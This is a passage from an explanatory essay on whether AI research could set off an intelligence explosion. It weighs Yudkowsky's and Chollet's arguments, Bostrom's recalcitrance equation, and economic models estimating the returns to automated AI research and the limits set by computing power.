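This ranking is plausible for people, but he gave no figures, and it may not carry over to AI. Human experts have to train each newcomer for years, while AI systems can copy a skill exactly, so a thousand copies of a good model could work together better than a thousand people. The four kinds of investment also affect one another. For example, the Transformer's advantage over older language models grew with computing power, so a better design was worth more in a larger model.

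### Why did brains grow?

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky used these facts in an argument that does not require measuring intelligence.

An animal can't use the same energy for both its brain and its immune system. Natural selection tends to balance the two, until a little extra energy for either would add about the same number of surviving offspring. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew, so improvements in brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

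In a short summary of the report, Yudkowsky stressed that this is evidence about marginal returns, meaning the value of a little more brain, and does not show how intelligence scales with brain size. The argument shows that better designs raised the value of extra tissue, but with any one design, each extra gram could still have been worth less than the one before.

The strongest rival reading is that evolution selected for having offspring, not for making discoveries. Yudkowsky acknowledged that von Neumann, often called the most intelligent person ever, had only one child. If early humans competed for mates by outwitting one another, someone slightly cleverer than the neighbours could have gained a great deal, even if the extra intelligence helped little with practical problems. An AI designing chips gains no such advantage from being slightly better. Brains could also have grown simply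 because food became easier to get, which would have made large brains easier to sustain.

He also noted that our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. If improvements had become steeply harder to find, he argued, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. But nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large, and selection for intelligence probably became stronger as people competed more with their wits, which could have shortened the second step.

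Yudkowsky answered the second point with the mathematics of mutations. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 per cent and 100,000 people, the probability is 6 per cent and the spread takes 768 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the probability would be 0.06 per cent and the spread would take about 77,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. Later improvements to the brain must therefore have given their bearers more than a tiny advantage.

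This is a good reply, but it again only puts a limit on how much intelligence helps with having children, which may be very different from how much it helps with research. The fossil evidence makes it hard to believe that useful gains in intelligence always need enormous increases in brain size, but it is little help in estimating what a mind beyond the human range would gain.

### Why humans and not chimpanzees?

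The difference in achievement is far larger than the difference in brain size. Yudkowsky reasoned that if modest changes to a mind made so much difference once, further changes could do so again.

The main alternative explanation, which AI Impacts also raised, is that humans owe their success more to culture than to better individual minds. On this view, the great gain came from crossing the threshold at which knowledge could accumulate, which a species can do only once. An AI trained on human writing starts with the benefits of that crossing, so we shouldn't expect it to gain them again.

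Yudkowsky set out this objection at length and did not claim to have refuted it. He replied that humans may be only just past the threshold, because we have to explain things to one another slowly in words, whereas AI systems could transfer entire skills. He acknowledged that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. But he cited the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, although it only improved an ability people already had. He was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed such thresholds, but doubted that all the important ones were behind us.

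In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued much as AI Impacts did that evolution had not been selecting for human abilities. A talent for science, technology or accumulating culture barely affected how many offspring a chimpanzee had, so evolution did little to improve it, and progress looked sudden once the talent began to matter. AI developers select for useful abilities all along, so Christiano expected their progress to be smoother.

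Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He considered three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture and gave each a rough probability. Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human (40 per cent), evolution may have overlooked it, as Christiano suggested (45 per cent), or the necessary skills may be too complex to evolve easily (15 per cent).

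He begins his case for the first with copying errors. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long a skill survives, so the value of culture could rise abruptly even under steady selection. One reader pointed out that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Each skill might become teachable at a different point, in which case the total number of teachable skills would rise smoothly.

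Another reader defended Christiano with the example of a physics student who starts studying abstract algebra. Someone who tested only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, although the student had been making steady progress in physics and just hadn't tried algebra before. Ngo accepted that people plan further ahead than evolution does, but thought AI researchers could also spend long periods looking in the wrong direction and then catch up quickly.

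Christiano's reply weakens the case for a sudden jump much more than the case for high returns. He can agree that a mind capable of science achieves vastly more than one that isn't, as long as developers pass through the stages in between. The cultural explanation challenges Yudkowsky's conclusion more strongly, because it attributes much of human success to something other than better individual minds.

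Yudkowsky made one prediction that others can now compare with events. He thought engineers who had built an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* would soon reach the human level, because most of the evolution needed for human intelligence had already happened by then. If the second step took as long as the first, he would conclude that the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. Language models are like neither species. They write essays and computer programs, which *Homo erectus* could not do, and the order and pace of evolution are a poor guide to which tasks will be difficult for them.

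### Is most of our intelligence outside our heads?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, took the cultural explanation further in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that a brain works only in combination with a suitable body, upbringing and environment, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. In his view, most of our ability to solve problems lies in books, computers and institutions, and it takes a whole civilisation to create an AI. He concluded that no single AI could create a better one, any more than a single person could.

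Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that almost all of those problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns.

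He illustrated this with coins. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well only with coins that have that bias. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience, so it works for a coin with any bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A person can also notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would miss. Each method is more general than the one before it, but none is perfectly general. Chollet is right that intelligence always suits some range of problems, but the range can be very wide, and an AI's could be wider than ours.

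Yudkowsky replied to the point about high IQs by saying that all humans have nearly the same brain design. He noted that even the most intelligent chimpanzee has never built a rocket, which doesn't prove that humans can't. His other example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. But Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact and the program could quickly play millions of games against itself, whereas new drugs and new governments can't be tested that way.

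He also proposed a thought experiment to test how much the environment holds research back. He guessed that progress might become 50 times faster if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but could not speed up any physical experiment, and at most five times faster if they thought at their normal speed but had computers 1,000 times faster. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If so, faster thinking would make no difference, which is very hard to believe.

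The mathematical results of 2026 count against Chollet's stronger claims. He wrote that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a smart contemporary human. An AI has since supplied the main ideas for solving a network problem that had been open for decades. But mathematics needs less from the outside world than almost any other field, so his more modest claim, that the value of intelligence depends on what a mind can observe and try, is still strong.

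Chollet's last argument was that science already improves itself, by producing better tools for doing science, and does not explode. Physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agreed that people can speed up problem-solving, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

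Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science had progressed at a steady pace. Chollet blamed bottlenecks and diminishing returns, which might also slow a single AI. Yudkowsky blamed badly run human institutions, a problem a single AI would not share. He denied that self-improving systems generally progress at a steady pace, since world economic output has grown exponentially. This is a good answer to the claim that such systems never grow exponentially, but population and investment grew as well, so output doesn't show what better thinking achieved by itself. The two men were also measuring different things, since economists can count output in dollars but there is no such unit for the importance of a discovery in physics.

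### Chess and the choice of ruler

Chess has better data, and Yudkowsky listed it among the evidence that seems to point both ways. Players have Elo ratings, in which a given gap always predicts the same result. Someone rated 400 points above an opponent should win by odds of ten to one, counting draws as half a win. When people run the same chess program on more and more computing power, each doubling adds roughly the same number of points, which looks clearly like diminishing returns.

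Most of the later improvement in chess programs came from better algorithms. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a rating of around 2,700, and Yudkowsky gives its computing power as 11.8 billion operations a second. About a decade later, Deep Rybka 3 was rated at 3,202 on an ordinary computer capable of 2.4 billion. A gap of 502 points implies odds of about 18 to one in the newer program's favor. The figure for Deep Blue's computing power leaves out its hundreds of chips built specially for chess, so the comparison overstates the gain from better algorithms, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

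Whether the returns to computing power are small depends on the measure. The table shows how the program would do against its original version if each doubling of computing power added 60 Elo points, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Computing power | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
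| 256 | 480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4,096 | 720 | 63 to 1 | 98.4% |
| 65,536 | 960 | 251 to 1 | 99.6% |

Every row describes the same games. Each further gain of 240 Elo points takes sixteen times as much computing power as the last. Returns diminish much more slowly when measured in odds, because sixteen times the computing power brings four times the odds. The program almost stops improving when measured by its share of the points. If computing power doubled every two years, the program's rating would rise in a straight line, its odds would rise exponentially, and its share of the points would flatten out.

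The right choice depends on what the improvement is for. A player who only wants to beat the original program has little to gain after the third row. But in a project with a hundred steps that all have to be right, the last fraction of a per cent can matter most. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes without error 37 per cent of the time, while one who gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time does so 90 per cent of the time.

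### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of returns into a single equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it is rising. O is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve.

The equation is useful because it separates two causes of faster progress that people often confuse, which are that improvement gets easier and that more effort goes into it. The effort can come from both people and the AI. Once the AI does most of the work, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear, so the AI keeps improving at a steady rate even as it becomes much harder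 to improve.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, a new AI might quickly take over spare computers or read a large stock of human writing. A reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* objected that both gains can happen only once and had probably been used up already, so the case for a fast rise has to rest on a huge increase in effort. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he found that many of Bostrom's examples were plausible descriptions of rapid improvement but gave no evidence that it would happen. He found that others, such as the suggestion that we might be one insight away from an explosion, restated the conclusion.

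Nobody has a way to observe recalcitrance, the equation's most important quantity, except by dividing effort by progress, so the equation fits any history. The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose recalcitrance is constant when one person measures intelligence as I. If another person measures the same system by the logarithm of I, recalcitrance rises in proportion to I. Although both are describing the same events, the second person will report that AI is getting harder to improve and the first will report that it is not.

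### What does not depend on the scale

Several claims in this debate therefore mean nothing until someone names a unit of measurement, including Chalmers's proportionality thesis and the claim that returns to intelligence are diminishing. The same is true of any value of k, since k counts improvements "of equal size". Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need exponentially larger brains for each equal step in intelligence, but this argument has the same weakness because nobody can say which steps were equal.

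Other findings hold on any scale that keeps systems in the same order. If one chess program beats another, it is better at chess by every reasonable measure. If a new algorithm matches an old one with a fifth of the computing power, this holds whether performance is measured in Elo points or in odds. Dates don't depend on the scale either, so we can tell whether generation times are shrinking without scoring the designs. But judging whether the later improvements are large enough to matter does require scoring them.

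Even ranking minds by intelligence can fail when the comparison covers many abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the common assumption that all minds fit roughly on one line from less to more intelligent. If AI is a strange kind of intelligence, the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and a high IQ test score does not guarantee ability elsewhere. The models that proved new theorems in 2026 and the models that struggled to invent a training method came from the same companies within months of each other. For recursive self-improvement, it makes more sense to ask how good a system is at AI research than how intelligent it is.

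Economists can measure part of this, because copies of an AI can be counted. Ord explains that many recent models track how efficiently AI uses computing power and leave out intelligence. If researchers double the efficiency of an AI that can do research as well as a person, the same computers can run twice as many copies, which amounts to twice as many researchers. Ord calls this an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He considers it a lower bound on what might happen, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would achieve more. The models therefore measure growth in the number of minds, the investment from which Yudkowsky expected the least.

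## How high must the returns to AI research be for progress to keep accelerating?

Counting copies of an AI, instead of scoring its intelligence, lets economists reuse a model that Charles Jones built in 1995 to explain ordinary technological progress. Ord gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each of them is. Whether progress can keep accelerating depends on the exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta).

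The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed it was at most 1, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. With a λ of 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β measures how much harder past progress makes the next discovery. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 per cent each time efficiency doubles, so it halves after two doublings. To maintain the original rate, the team would have to become 1.8 times as large with each doubling if λ is 0.6, or 2.4 times as large if λ is 0.4.

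Most industries have had to keep hiring more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) documented this pattern. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research labour, according to the summary in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The United States supplied that labour by expanding its research workforce about a hundredfold over seven decades.

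### When AI does the research

Suppose AI can do everything human researchers do, and the computing power available to run it stays fixed at K. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so L = KA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δK^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires λ > β. Economists usually state this as a condition on their ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to software research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

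With a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency calls for 1.8 times as many researchers and supplies twice as many, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long. With a λ of 0.4, r is 0.8. Each doubling then calls for 2.4 times as many researchers but still supplies only twice as many, and the next one takes about 1.07 times as long. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 and 0.9 in these examples.)

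Researchers can estimate the ratio from history because it connects two growth rates. When research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of cumulative effort. But r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress speeds up, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 0.12 and a β of 0.1 also give an r of 1.2, but each doubling would then take 0.99 times as long as the last, so few people would notice the acceleration.

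Efficiency gains translate most simply into more automated researchers when efficiency means the cost of running a model. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this fall to software. A fully automated workforce could therefore grow a hundredfold within months or years.

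If efficiency instead means the cost of training, improvements produce better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. Many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one, in which case the assumption understates the gain.

### Estimates of r

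The condition β > 0 seems to hold for software, as it does for farming. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), which both found that past progress in algorithms does not make further progress accelerate unless something else also grows. These findings leave open whether a growing AI workforce would be enough.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to answer this in 2025 with historical data from three areas of AI research. They used training efficiency to measure output, and the number of people who had published papers in each area to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges that Ho and Whitfill considered 90 per cent likely to contain the true values were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last of these excludes a slowdown.

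The table shows how much the outcome varies within those ranges. It assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software improvements in training.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 46 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 11 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 10 months |
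| 3.2 | 0.22 | 6 months |

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for the three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. They assumed that r stays constant and that no other limit intervenes.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones assumed that researchers get in one another's way. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from computing power, which was growing rapidly at the same time. For example, much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only as training budgets rose. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

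If λ is really 1 and the average estimate of the ratio of λ to β is right, β must be about 0.72. Progress still accelerates, but the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17. Overestimating the ratio itself would matter more. If an estimate of 1.4 is more than 40 per cent too high, the true r is below 1 and progress slows down.

Counting authors could also make the estimate of r too high. If people in neighbouring fields contributed to the progress, and their numbers grew faster than those of the authors that Ho and Whitfill counted, then effort rose by more than measured and the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training and better software for letting models use tools. Including these would raise r.

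Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* concludes from the evidence on diminishing returns that software progress is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimates, but the data behind them are too limited to support a much stronger claim.

### Three links that must multiply to more than one

Full automation makes the model simple because the research workforce grows in step with efficiency. While people still do much of the work, a better model adds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three elasticities and ask whether their product is above one:

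- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- how much research effort rises when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithmic efficiency rises

Jones writes the return to research as λ/β, the same ratio as r. Chan and colleagues assume that the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. This is equivalent to setting the product of the other two factors to one, so the remaining condition is that r must be above 1.

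Research effort here includes staff and the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending, reasoning that a company that spends sensibly puts most money where a little more would help most. They found estimates that staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, and settled on a threefold annual rise in research effort. For efficiency, they used a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for the initial stage of training falls to a third each year. Effort and efficiency both triple each year, so their estimate of the return to research is 1.

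This is lower than Ho and Whitfill's range, although it should be higher. Chan and colleagues point out that counting labour alone should give a smaller return than counting labour and computing power together. The studies use different data, but we would expect this mismatch if some of the gains attributed to researchers in the estimates from author counts came from more computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining results from many benchmarks. AI models gain about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective computing power, which is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This is an elasticity of 6.5 in the units of their model. The estimate comes from a regression of the scores on computing power, and it assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase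 in computing power would.

The last unknown is how much more research gets done when a model improves by one point. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large the increase would have to be for progress to keep accelerating. With a return to research of 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

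Gaining one more point takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. Ideas are harder to find after that gain, and with a return of 1, keeping up the pace takes 15 per cent more research effort. If the better model supplies less than that, the rest has to come from more staff or more chips.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. The table shows its value under other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and under one hypothetical case in which research effort grows fivefold a year.

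| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% |

The invented case may not be far-fetched. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now rising much faster than before but efficiency is not, the return to research has fallen. The tenfold estimate, which covers every stage of development, is evidence against such a fall.

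### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the return. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Studies had not then clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

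Staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold of 15 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three elasticities, about 0.56.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it rests on people's impressions of their own productivity. It also comes from Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8, so the two numbers may describe different models. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

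A larger problem is that labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, because they still share the same chips for experiments. The return falls to about 3 per cent a point, below every threshold in the table, including the one based on tenfold efficiency growth.

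Another way of estimating the same number is also discouraging for today's models. Suppose a company can either upgrade its AI researchers or run more copies of the old ones. A 2023 study examined how far extra computing power at the time of use can replace extra training, and Cunningham and colleagues infer from it that one more point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The effect on total research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. To reach 15 per cent a point, this share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, and nearly all if it is worth only 15 per cent more. No leading company publishes the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. The 2023 study also predates models that can carry out research tasks on their own.

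Even so, the return may not stay low. Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made much more difference to research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite the upward trend in surveys and companies' reports, which they find convincing even though the individual figures are doubtful.

An average over 16 points could hide this rise. Suppose the first eight points had raised staff productivity by 50 per cent and the next eight had raised it to four times its original level. The average gain per point would still be 9 per cent, but each of the later points would have added 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore say that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. They would most like companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and how much of the technical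 progress comes from AI.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who correctly predicted the fall in the cost of solar power, interprets similar numbers more pessimistically. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) used Cunningham and colleagues' model and concluded that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

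Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 per cent would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be, which is more optimistic than Naam is. But their figure treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in total research effort. Labour is only a third of the research budget, and allowing for that makes the loop about five times too weak, at the optimistic end of Naam's range. The evidence is therefore consistent with his figure, provided that better models can't also make the other two-thirds of the budget go further, for example by designing cheaper experiments.

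*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's supporting arguments. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of research, and that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. Naam also argues that faster progress will take exponentially more money and computing power, and that there is no evidence yet that progress has accelerated.

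The claim about shrinking speed-ups conflicts with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the return is rising. Survey evidence so far favours their view, since a fourfold gain reported in 2026 followed a period with no clear gain. However, returns could easily start to diminish later, once AI has taken over the parts of research that suit it best.

As with chess ratings, whether returns appear to diminish depends on the scale. If productivity rises by 9 per cent for each point on the Epoch index, a graph of productivity against the index curves upwards. But a graph of productivity against effective computing power flattens, because gaining 16 points takes nearly twelve times as much effective computing power and raises productivity only fourfold.

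Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids this ambiguity because rescaling the index changes the second and third elasticities in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. The condition also implies that the relevant graph is research effort against algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if effort rises more than in proportion to efficiency, so a flattening curve on this graph supports Naam. If the return were 2, effort would need to rise only a little faster than the square root of efficiency, and a flattening curve would be compatible with acceleration. A curve that flattens against dollars or years would not settle the question in either case.

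Smith also describes a study by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Jones's terms, this means that β is above zero, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts. That makes an explosion less likely than if β were zero, but the study doesn't show that β is larger than λ.

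METR's measurements of AI agents are better evidence for Naam's view. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which human volunteers had already made much faster. Interviews with the volunteers suggested that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less than that, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach but can't climb for the rest. The agents' results come from a single run on a single problem, and a newer model might get further.

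The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and that AI now has an enormous amount of these qualities. If he is right, many useful ideas are still within reach because human researchers never had time to pursue them. That would make β low for a while after automation, but it would not keep β low once those ideas were used up. A low β measured before then could be badly misleading.

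Naam's remaining argument, that nobody could see an acceleration, has held up less well. In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change, although METR relied partly on unpublished company data. Such an acceleration could still happen with a loop below the threshold. If AI improves while people keep adding staff and chips, progress can speed up for some time even if the loop could not sustain the acceleration on its own.

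### Several weak loops can add up

Besides feeding the software loop, better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this in one version of their model by adding the strengths of two economic loops to that of the software loop. One economic loop runs through computing power and data for training, and the other through computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Progress accelerates only if the three strengths sum to more than one. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the two economic loops must together supply more than 0.44.

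Nobody has measured the economic loops well enough to say whether they can keep progress accelerating. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending, so budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current sales. These loops are also slow, because companies have to build data centres before the money can improve a model.

The general theory comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), who studied networks of technologies that improve one another. Suppose, for example, that a 1 per cent advance in software makes software improve 0.7 per cent faster and hardware 0.4 per cent faster, and that a 1 per cent advance in hardware makes hardware improve 0.7 per cent faster and software 0.4 per cent faster. Either technology alone would slow down, because 0.7 is below one. But when both advance by 1 per cent, each improves 1.1 per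 cent faster, so the pair accelerates.

Chan and colleagues also report from the same work that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Forethought similarly thinks that AI could cause an explosion through chip design and production if software alone is not enough. Returns to software research below the threshold would therefore rule out only the quickest route to an explosion, which is through software alone.

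### Why a short record cannot settle it

Even with good measurements, it would take a long time to tell acceleration from a slowdown. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year, then after three doublings the process with an r of 1.2 is ten weeks ahead of a steady exponential, and the one with an r of 0.8 is eleven weeks behind it. Current estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ by far more than these gaps.

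The value of r can also change over time. Chan and colleagues point out that it must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. It could also rise for a time if AI researchers found ways to learn more from each experiment. An r of 1.2 would transform the world if it lasted for thirty doublings, but would make little difference if it lasted for only three.

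Estimates of past returns also come from conditions very different from those in an automated laboratory. Economists have tested models like Jones's on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would mean doublings within months or weeks. Cunningham and colleagues' method for measuring the return to research is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate, so it becomes unreliable once progress accelerates.

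The workforce would also be far larger than those of today's leading companies, which employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to estimate that the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once models reach expert level at today's running costs.

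An increase of that size matters even if r is below 1. Suppose the workforce grows ten-thousandfold when research is automated, with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5. Research immediately becomes 40 times as fast. It then slows by about 7 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, so it would return to its old pace only after 53 doublings. Some physical limit would probably end the process long before that.

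The result depends heavily on whether λ stays at 0.4 across such a large increase, and estimates based on a few thousand people can't show that it would. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that running many agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. If λ fell to 0.1 at that scale, ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress only 2.5 times as fast.

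## Could shortages of computing power, data or human judgement stop the acceleration?

Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30 per cent of the time in an AI research project. If AI doubles the speed of coding, a 100-day project takes 85 days, so research goes about 18 per cent faster (100 ÷ 85). If coding becomes ten times as fast, research goes 37 per cent faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 days of work would remain, so research would be only about 43 per cent faster.

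The other work is a bottleneck, an input that limits progress no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. But the calculation assumes that researchers always need the same mix of coding and other work. When coding takes almost no time, a team might build five versions of an idea instead of spending a week choosing one. Economists call two inputs substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when it can't.

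The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of one puts a ceiling on output. That ceiling disappears when σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes.

The main dispute is about the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A company might run millions of AI researchers and still have too few chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula for economic production:

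Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the speed of research, K is computing power for experiments and L is the labour of human and AI researchers. All three equal 1 today. The table shows how fast research becomes if L grows while K stays at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
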